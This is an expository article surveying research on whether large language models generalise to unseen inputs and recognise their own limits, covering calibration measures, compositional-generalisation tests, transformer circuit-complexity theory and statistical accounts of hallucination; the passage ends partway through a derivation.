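# Whether large language models can transfer learning to unseen situations and recognise their own limitations

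## What counts as an unseen situation, and what counts as knowing one's limits

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about how far the skills a model learns in training carry over to situations unlike its training text, and about how well it can tell what it does not know or cannot do. These questions are separate, but they are linked in practice because a model that fails on unfamiliar work does much less damage if it warns the user. A good part of the disagreement comes from people using "unseen" and "knows" to mean different things.

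### How developers train a language model and how people use it

Most current models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and predict each token from those before it. To a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ such a model assigns the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The network is usually a transformer, a design in which each position in the text draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention.

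*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes the stages of training in unusual detail. In pre-training, the developers had their largest model predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. They then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the developers updated the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. They finished with supervised fine-tuning, further training on demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted. The order varies between developers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography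 to AI* (2026) outlines a common sequence in which fine-tuning on labelled examples comes before reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a separate reward model scores each response.

The K2-Horizon team applied reinforcement learning in five domains, one of which was following instructions "with abstention", meaning declining to answer when appropriate. A model's readiness to write "I don't know" can therefore be trained like any other skill.

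After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt and the model continues it. If the prompt includes a few worked examples, the model can often learn the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For longer jobs, software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. All this makes it harder to define what "the model" can do. For example, a model with a calculator in its harness can add eight-digit numbers without having learned how.

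### Four senses of "unseen"

Suppose that someone trains a small model to add numbers of up to five digits and then tests it.

The mildest test is a new instance of a familiar task, such as 48,207 + 9,316 when that pair did not occur in training. There are ten billion ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100,000, so a model trained on a million of them has covered only one in ten thousand and cannot pass by memorising sums. Classical learning theory deals with this case, in which the test pair still comes from the training distribution, meaning the range of examples the model trained on and their frequencies.

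A new combination places a familiar skill in an unfamiliar context. For example, a model that has seen sums only as bare digits, and stories only about other things, might have to add two numbers in a story about beekeepers pooling their hives. A test of greater length applies the same column-by-column procedure to eight-digit numbers, and success on it is called length generalisation. A new rule is an operation that the model never practised and that the prompt defines, such as adding column by column and discarding every carry, so that 58 and 67 make 15. Researchers call all three "out-of-distribution", though a model may handle one and fail at another.

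Good performance on new examples of a familiar kind does not show how a model will behave on other inputs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings that broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still made the counts match. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero for an untrained network. The researchers also trained two more models with extra data, one with data chosen to help with this task and the other with data chosen to hinder it. All three models reached the same minimal error on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the broken ones. The training objective scores predictions only on text that occurs,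 so it does not determine how a model handles text that never occurs. The model's use of the counting rule on broken strings must therefore have come from something else, such as the network's design or the way training searches for a solution.

The four senses overlap. Adding without carries, for example, is a new rule, but it could equally be called a new combination of known steps. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 would replace the categories with a continuous spectrum of distance from what a model has seen, and says current models do well with requests that combine familiar distributions. The spectrum is probably an accurate description, but the categories are still useful for designing tests because each requires a different check on the training data.

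Outsiders cannot check a commercial model's training data for contamination, meaning the presence of a test question or a close copy of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" that combines publicly available web material with datasets, some of them private, and with text that other models produced. The size of the training data makes the problem worse. Arithmetic without carries seems new, for example, but mathematicians have written about it. Training data can also include material that no person wrote. The pre-training data for K2-Horizon include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of which cover reasoning, planning and games.

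A few developers publish their data. The K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of it, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller open model, comes with the data mixture for every major stage. With a corpus in hand, a researcher can search for the exact wording of a test question, but must still judge whether a paraphrase, or a different problem with the same structure, counts as "seen". Writing questions after a model's data were collected doesn't guarantee that they are new in kind. What counts as unseen also changes with further training. When the K2-Horizon team found in evaluation that their model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, they fine-tuned it on demonstrations aimed at that gap, after which those formats were no longer unfamiliar.

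### Four senses of knowing one's limits

"Knowing what it doesn't know" is just as vague. Psychologists study the human version as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the term for language models. The term covers at least four abilities.

A model may know which facts it knows. Asked for the birthplace of an obscure painter, it names the town if it learned the answer in training and otherwise says it can't tell. It may predict its success at a task, such as by estimating how likely it is to get an eight-digit sum right before trying it. It may notice an error it has already made, such as a dropped carry in a finished sum. Or it may report an internal state, as when it writes that it carried a one from the tens column and part of the network did work that way.

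A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and not all of them require much self-knowledge. Anyone who can add can find a dropped carry, whoever did the sum, and anyone who has watched small models fail at long sums can predict that this one will fail too. Reporting an internal state is different. One definition of introspection that Liu and colleagues cite requires knowledge that originates in internal states and is inaccessible to outside observers, and a test of it has to show that the model does better than a well-informed outsider. The survey also records a deflationary reading, that models may produce the language of doubt and self-correction because their training text is full of it. A correct "I'm not sure" is weak evidence against that reading, since people also say it most often about obscure things. Liu and colleagues call the evidence on awareness of knowledge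 limits mixed.

Most experiments on the subject compare a model's stated confidence with its results, and the comparison can measure calibration or discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated model gives a set of answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Discrimination is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

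Take three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 | perfect | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | perfect | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on 70, 90% on the other 30 | 70 and 0 | about 26 points too confident on average | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to check, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Model B's results form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850. Counting each tie as half gives (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. Model C is badly overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past results could correct this by reading "99%" as right and "90%" as wrong, whereas no relabelling could separate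 model A's right answers from its wrong ones.

The AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions. If half of a test is two-digit sums and half is twenty-digit sums, the adder can score well just by stating less confidence when the numbers are long. Psychologists use a measure called the M-ratio to try to separate the quality of a person's confidence from their skill at the task. It divides the first by the second, so a value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information on which the answer was based. Liu and colleagues report that language models' scores on measures of this kind are generally weak to moderate.

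### Where the dispute began

The argument over generalisation is older than language models. In 1988 connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple linked units, was newly popular. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, set out to show that it could not succeed. They started from productivity. A person who knows how to add can in principle work out any number of sums, and a person who knows English can understand any number of sentences. Errors on long ones come from limits of memory and attention, which is why pencil and paper help. Connectionists replied that real human abilities are finite, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity, which doesn't require unlimited abilities. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous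 phrase book might well have such gaps, because one can learn any page without the others, but ordinary speakers don't. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that a mind can rearrange, and that units linked by association have no such parts.

They allowed that a network might explain systematicity, but only by implementing a symbol-processing machine. The challenge was then to explain systematicity with a network that did not merely implement such a machine. Several connectionists offered models, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

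The psychologist Gary Marcus tested the argument with experiments. *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) concluded that the networks then popular could not extend a universal relationship beyond their "training space", the region of possible inputs in which the training examples lie. In his simplest demonstration, retold in *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), a network learned to copy four-digit binary numbers from even examples only, such as 1010 and 0100. When shown 1111, the network generally answered 1110, whereas people answer 1111.

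The network failed because back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting weights, scales each change to a connection by the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input digit was always 0, so its connections never changed. Each output unit also learns only from its own error, so learning to copy the first three digits does not help the network copy the fourth. Marcus trained another network to invert all sixteen numbers but copy only the even ones. Its inversion examples included numbers ending in 1, but it still could not copy 1111. He added that answering 1110 is a sound inference from the copying examples, in which the last digit was never 1. People do not draw that inference, however. After two minutes of listening to syllables in the pattern "ga na ga", even seven-month-old infants could tell that pattern from another when both used entirely new syllables.

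Marcus's result concerns networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by back-propagation. He did not claim that networks cannot represent rules, and a network that encodes a whole number as the activity of one unit copies any number. The result does not transfer directly to transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text.

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the field's standard test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It is a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left, then jump. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for translation. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about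 93% right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In the third test, the networks learned "jump" only as a single word, along with every use of "walk", "run" and "look". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% right.

In the terms used above, the networks mastered new instances but failed at greater lengths and at one kind of new combination. However, the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, apparently because the action of turning left occurs inside many other commands, so the networks had already seen it combined with other actions. Adding a few composed "jump" commands to the training set also helped, but only gradually. Adding 8 brought accuracy on the others to 38.3%, 16 to 77.8%, and 32 to 88.4%. A learner that had grasped the rule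 would have gone straight from failing these commands to getting them all right. The errors were also odd, in that one network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves had doubts about it, and in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) they and João Loula built new tests from words that the networks had already learned well. The networks generalised considerably more on these tests, but the researchers thought they still had not learned the underlying system.

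Five years after their earlier study, Lake and Baroni reached a different answer in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They took a small standard transformer and changed only its training. They trained it on a stream of short episodes, each with its own word meanings, whereas ordinary training uses one set of meanings throughout. In each episode the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then combine them, an approach called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. On the "jump" test, an ordinarily trained transformer was wrong 99.27% of the time, and the new training reduced the error to 0.22%. In a separate task with invented words, people gave the rule-following answer in 80.7% of cases and the network in 82.4%.

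On SCAN's longer sequences, however, the meta-trained network got everything wrong. Lake and Baroni explain that the method can handle new items when the network has practised that kind of episode, but does not by itself extend to unpractised kinds. One can read the results as refuting Fodor and Pylyshyn, since an ordinary network with no symbolic machinery behaved systematically, or as another instance of Marcus's point, with a larger training space.

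### Three positions

People who study language models now hold roughly one of three views. Some think that models interpolate between stored patterns, so their answers get worse as cases become less similar to the training data. SCAN's length test fits this view, because nearly all of the few successes were on sequences barely longer than those in training. Others think that models can learn rules that apply to anything of the right type, so a model that has learned the rule for addition will also add eight-digit numbers correctly. Marcus's one-unit network shows that a network can represent a rule, but whether ordinary training finds one is still an open question. A third group thinks that models recombine learned parts and can handle new arrangements as long as each part has appeared in enough different settings. The gradual improvement as the number of "jump" examples increases seems to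 fit this view.

François Chollet, a critic of large language models, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he asks how much experience a system needed before it succeeded. Yann LeCun, another critic, objects to token-by-token generation itself, on the grounds that errors build up.

The three views are hard to tell apart because parts can themselves be stored patterns, and a model may have a rule for one task and many stored examples for another. Failure on longer problems doesn't settle the question either, since people who know how to add also make more mistakes with eight digits than with two. Defenders of neural networks can also use Fodor and Pylyshyn's distinction between what someone knows and what their memory and attention allow. The kind of error is better evidence than the score. A system that follows a rule but is short of memory should make errors more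 or less at random, and should improve when it has somewhere to write. A system that never had the rule should fail wherever the training examples ran out, as the copying network did with the last digit.

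## Theory: what a transformer can compute and what it can learn to extend

Theorists can prove why having somewhere to write intermediate results helps a transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers, and its developers choose how many before training. In each layer, all positions in the input use attention to update their own lists of numbers at the same time. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A 60-layer network takes 60 steps to read a sum, whether it has five digits or five thousand.

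This is enough for some tasks, such as checking whether a string of bits contains a 0, which can be done by looking at all the bits at once. Other tasks seem to need steps in sequence. If someone repeatedly rearranges a row of five cups, the only obvious ways to work out the final order are to follow the rearrangements one by one or to combine them in stages, and more rearrangements take more stages.

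### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists make this exact by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates in which signals travel one way from input to output. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 adds the majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. This makes TC0 larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority on inputs of every length.

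Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the proof that transformers fall within these classes. The proof builds a small circuit for each arithmetic operation in a layer, then joins the circuits layer by layer. Since the number of layers is constant, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The class depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. One pass stays within AC0 if each number has a fixed number of bits, and within TC0 if the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to count the positions. Most theorists assume logarithmic growth, because a network with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over an ever longer text.

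TC0 lies inside the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, but when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved that TC0 is smaller than that class. Claims that a transformer cannot do something in one pass therefore usually rest on a conjecture. For example, tracking five objects, such as the cups, through any number of rearrangements is beyond TC0 only if TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

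### Counting, and the trouble with parity

The circuit classes set a ceiling on what one pass can compute. A small programming language called C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, sets a floor, because anyone can translate a program in it into a working transformer. Its central operation is prefix counting:

C(i) = #[ j ≤ i : B(j) ]

Here B is any yes-or-no property of a position, and C(i) is the number of positions up to i that have it. An attention head can do this counting by attending equally to all positions up to i, which gives the fraction of them that have the property. A program can add and subtract counts, compare the result with a constant and use the answer as a new property to count.

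A one-line program can compute majority by checking whether the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is greater than zero. On 11010 that is 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is yes. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly longer program for matching brackets nested up to four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 at every position and equals 0 at the end. Neither program uses the length of the input, so both work at any length.

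Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A C-RASP program can count the 1s but has no operation for finding the remainder after division by two. Checking whether the count equals 1, 3, 5 and so on would take more comparisons for longer strings, and a program has a fixed size. A family of circuits can use more gates for longer inputs, so parity is in TC0 even though no C-RASP program computes it.

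Parity is also hard to learn, for a different reason. Changing any single bit changes the answer, whereas in a majority vote one bit matters only when the result is close. A function's average sensitivity is the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For strings of n bits, it is n for parity and grows only like √n for majority. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer computes a very sensitive function, its output is also very sensitive to its weights. The weights that compute such a function are therefore isolated points, and training has little to guide it to them because it proceeds by small improvements.

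### Three questions in one

Asking whether a transformer can compute parity might mean asking whether some setting of its weights computes it, whether training finds such a setting, or whether the setting found in training still works on longer strings. People often answer one of these questions and draw conclusions about another. A suitable setting exists for parity, but ordinary training usually fails to find it.

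C-RASP has been most useful for predicting how transformers perform on longer strings. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues studied an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to some length. They proved that this learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. Results from real training match C-RASP's predictions fairly well. In *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025), a group of tasks all lie in TC0, but transformers extend only some of them to longer inputs, in line with C-RASP. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), Yang, Veseli and colleagues compared strings built from the blocks "ab" and "aabb" with strings built from "ab" and "bbaa". The two tasks look almost identical, but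 transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters did much better on longer strings in one than in the other. The researchers also found a procedure that decides, for any pattern a finite-state machine can check, whether C-RASP can express it.

A guarantee that a model will eventually generalise is weak, however, if it doesn't specify how long the training examples must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP programs in general, even when it is given the target program's size and the program has only two levels of counting. For transformers with a fixed number of bits, the length has a bound that is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case training needs a string that long. The researchers also cite an older addition experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned 15-digit sums but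 could not do 20-digit ones, while training on 30 digits carried over to 60. Beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

### What intermediate steps add, and what they cost

When a model writes a token and then reads it back, the next pass starts from the result of the last one. The number of layers stays the same, but the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the chain of thought. In the cups example, the model can write the new order after each rearrangement, so each pass has only one rearrangement to apply.

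Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing t tokens. The gain depends on how t grows with the length of the input, n:

- If t grows like the logarithm of n, almost nothing changes, and they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
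- If t grows in proportion to n, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, which covers both parity and the cups.
- If t may be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

Every token requires one pass through the whole network. To decide whether a route connects two points in a directed graph, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a number of tokens that grows with the square of the input length, so a thousand-token input needs roughly a million steps. They thought that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would often be impractical. The proofs also use a slightly modified transformer, and they establish only that suitable weights exist.

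A model that has learned from short chains of thought may still go wrong on long ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that with a fixed vocabulary, C-RASP programs that write intermediate steps still solve only problems in TC0. The guarantee of extending to longer inputs therefore restores the limit that chain of thought had removed. The obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and looking things up by position, both of which transformers extend badly to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues overcame them by numbering the items with special marker tokens, more of which are needed as the problem grows, and by recording each change of value as it happens. With unlimited markers, an idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs. A real model reads texts of limited length, so a limited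 number of markers would be enough.

The wording of the steps matters even for parity. In the format that Kraus and colleagues recommend, a model given 1101 writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops once it has written more words than the input has 1s. The last word is the answer. The model only has to alternate the words and compare two counts, without finding its place in the input. Kraus and colleagues trained networks of 25 million parameters on strings of up to 30 bits. Networks that learned this format still worked at 60 bits, but networks that learned a more obvious one failed. When the task was tracking five objects, networks that used markers alone worked at up to 1.7 times the training length, and those that also recorded the changes worked at greater lengths.

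### Seven theories against experiment

Each of these theories leaves something out, so they disagree about which tasks should be hard. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories and proves new results where a theory had no prediction for a task. It covers AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, along with three others. The star-free theory assumes that each attention head picks out a single position, so a network can register the order of events but can't count. MPC (massively parallel computation) treats positions as computers that exchange limited messages in rounds. BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) measures how much information must pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. Except for sensitivity, the theories concern only whether a solution exists. All seven describe a single pass without chain of thought.

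The tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, matching brackets, looking up an item by its position and finding paths in graphs. In "hop" tasks, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this once, twice or three times. The researchers counted a task as solved at a given size if accuracy reached 90% on a scale where chance is 0, and as easy if a model solved it at the largest size.

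To test learning, they trained each four-layer transformer on inputs of a single size, between 8 and 256, using 256 to 65,536 examples, and tested it on new inputs of that size. To test length generalisation, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding position. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained models, from GPT-4o mini (July 2024) to GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), with reasoning switched off and inputs of up to 128 items. The table shows how often each theory was right. As a crude comparison, the last row gives the score for calling every task hard.

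| Theory | Majority | Parity | Learning | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard | hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | hard | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | easy | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
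| Sensitivity | easy | hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Everything is hard" | hard | hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

No theory fits all the results. Among the theories that cover the whole suite, C-RASP does best. It clearly beats the yardstick on the small networks, but the yardstick beats every theory on the pretrained models. Predictions of "hard" were correct much more often than predictions of "easy". In the learning experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. We would expect this difference if most of the theories show only that a solution exists, or that nothing rules one out, because training may still fail to find it.

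Networks learned majority easily, and those trained on at most 32 bits still got it right at 256. This is hard to reconcile with the view that these networks only interpolate between stored examples, and it contradicts the theories in which a head picks out single positions. C-RASP wrongly classes the one-hop task as hard because its attention is always an even average, which gives it no efficient way to look something up by content. Small networks learned that task, and 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and position encoding extended it to 256 symbols. When the task required chaining lookups, the networks managed two hops only on strings of 8 symbols and never managed three.

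The networks failed to learn parity even on their training data. With strings of 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. There are only 256 such strings, so the networks did not even memorise a short table that they had seen many times. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the barrier is optimisation. Several theories correctly predicted the failure, but on the grounds that no solution exists or that counting cannot express one. The form of training made a large difference on another task, deciding whether a graph contains a given connection. The networks failed to learn this when the training data labelled only the final answer, but mostly succeeded when the question came first and the data labelled every connection as matching or not.

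The networks could also learn a task without being able to extend it. They learned to match brackets of limited depth at every size, but those trained on short strings did badly on long ones. With unlimited depth and one type of bracket, they failed to learn the task at sizes above 64. Yet one run with no position encoding trained on sizes up to 32 and worked at 256. A C-RASP program can solve this task by simple counting, so that run may have found the counting solution. It was one success among 135 runs, so the claim that transformers can extend this task may describe a rare accident of training.

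Without reasoning, the pretrained models could only check whether all bits are 1 and whether a graph contains a given connection at the largest size. They failed at majority and at looking up an item by position, both of which a four-layer network can learn. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task. These failures may understate GPT-5's ability, because the bracket task required an awkward answer format and some of the addition attempts ran out of tokens.

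### Which examples teach a model to take more steps

GPT-5 learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, in which a reward may depend only on the final answer. It is not obvious why such a reward should teach a model a step-by-step method, or one that extends to longer problems. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data*, analysed a task simple enough to prove results about. The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and it may write other points before it answers.

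If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can find the end of the right chain in one pass for every n. A single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the chain one link at a time. It can also earn nearly full reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end, so the reward does not distinguish the two methods.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the mix of training examples. If a fixed share of them start within a few links of the end, training brings the probability that every step is a forward step arbitrarily close to 1, in a time that grows with n². The method also works from starting points farther from the end than any in training. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a training time exponential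 in n.

The difference comes from how much a better step raises the chance of a reward. On a long walk, an untrained model will almost certainly jump to a distant point before it arrives, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. A small improvement in one step therefore barely changes the chance of a reward, so training gets almost no signal. When the model starts two links away, a better step directly raises that chance, and the same weights govern steps everywhere on the chain.

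The proof covers a one-layer network with simplified attention that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. It concerns longer walks on chains of a fixed size, so it does not establish unlimited length generalisation. To test whether the effect holds in practice, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. They rewarded correct final answers in the required format and tested the model on problems at difficulty level 15. After training only on that level, it got 52.9% right. Training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix of levels 1 to 10, which included nothing as hard as the test, gave 91.6%. A second model, which had first learned from worked solutions to easier problems, showed the same pattern at level 20, scoring 43.15% after training on hard problems alone and 78.68%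 after training on levels 1 to 17.

Training on only very simple examples failed too. The failure on hard examples was milder than in the theorem, where the model learns next to nothing. Still, the experiment is evidence that whether a model extends a method to unseen situations can depend on the range of difficulty in its training data, even when the architecture and reward stay the same. A model that fails on longer problems may therefore have been trained on the wrong examples.

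### Applying the theorems to a large model with tools

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the limit on fixed depth holds for a single pass of any standard transformer, however many parameters it has. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, avoid the limit because their depth is not fixed. But the limit only rules out handling inputs of every length. For any one length, a big enough network could store all the answers in a table, and a deep network may handle every case that users give it. The theorems do not establish the length at which a particular model will fail.

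The seven theories apply even less to a model that can write and run code. Such a model can find the parity of a million bits by writing a short program and leaving the million steps to the computer that runs it. The model must still recognise that the problem calls for counting, write the program correctly and pass it the right data, and none of the theories covers those abilities. A proof that transformers cannot compute parity by prefix counting is therefore a reason to be wary when the model answers at once, without writing anything down, but no reason to expect a wrong answer when it uses a code interpreter.

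The theory of learning is newer and less developed than the theory of circuits. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds on the training lengths that multi-layer networks need. It leaves bounds for gradient-based training, which developers use in practice, as a major task for future work and suggests starting with one layer. The results on generalisation mostly concern longer inputs or more steps, and they offer little guidance on whether a model can follow a new rule stated in the prompt or combine skills learned from different kinds of text.

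## Theory: why a model trained on text gives confident wrong answers

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The limits on what a transformer can compute do not explain such errors, because storing a date takes almost no computation. Some of the theory about hallucinations covers only base models, which have finished pre-training and had no further training. Other arguments concern the later stages of training, and one theorem covers every computable system.

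### Base models: facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good base model would hallucinate even if its training text contained no errors. Their argument is about facts that no rule predicts, such as birthdays or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training documents are true and drawn independently from one unchanging source, and that each contains at most one such fact.

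Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contained that person's birthday. The next new statement from the same source is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new statements will give a birthday that the corpus lacks. This way of estimating how much a corpus leaves out is called the Good–Turing estimate and goes back to Alan Turing.

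The second step uses calibration, which here applies to the probability that a model writes a statement, not to the confidence it expresses. If a calibrated model writes each of a group of statements with probability one in a million, then on average each makes up about a millionth of the source text. A model that never wrote an unseen birthday would not be calibrated, because it would give zero probability to statements that make up a fifth of new text. So at least about 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model writes must be ones that were not in its training text.

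The last step is that the model has to guess these. With 365 possible dates and nothing to favour the right one, 364 guesses in 365 are wrong, so the model hallucinates on roughly 19.9% of the birthdays it writes. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small corrections

where the singleton rate is the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once. The corrections shrink as the corpus grows and as the possible falsehoods outnumber the truths. In a later version of the theorem, by Kalai and colleagues, they come to about two percentage points in this example, so the proven minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%. With a million statements the minimum would be under 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. The same theorem includes a calibrated learner whose error rate is about equal to the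 singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

The model may have memorised all 20 million singletons. They are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing. The bound is also weak for facts that occur many times, such as the capitals of countries. Books and articles usually occur many times too, on CVs and publishers' pages, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, although they are notorious for it. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. There is also no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer, so the failures on long sums need one of the explanations in the previous section.

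The proof also needs the unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data. If people eat the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn the habit and do better than the bound. *Innovation* (2026) points out that with this assumption alone, the bound no longer constrains the model once the corpus is large enough. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala also assume that the unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

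### Base models: from writing to judging

The 2025 paper derives the singleton bound from a more general idea, which is that any language model can also serve as a judge of statements. Take a test that is half real training text and half plausible errors chosen at random, and let the model call a text valid if it would write that text with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

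error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold.

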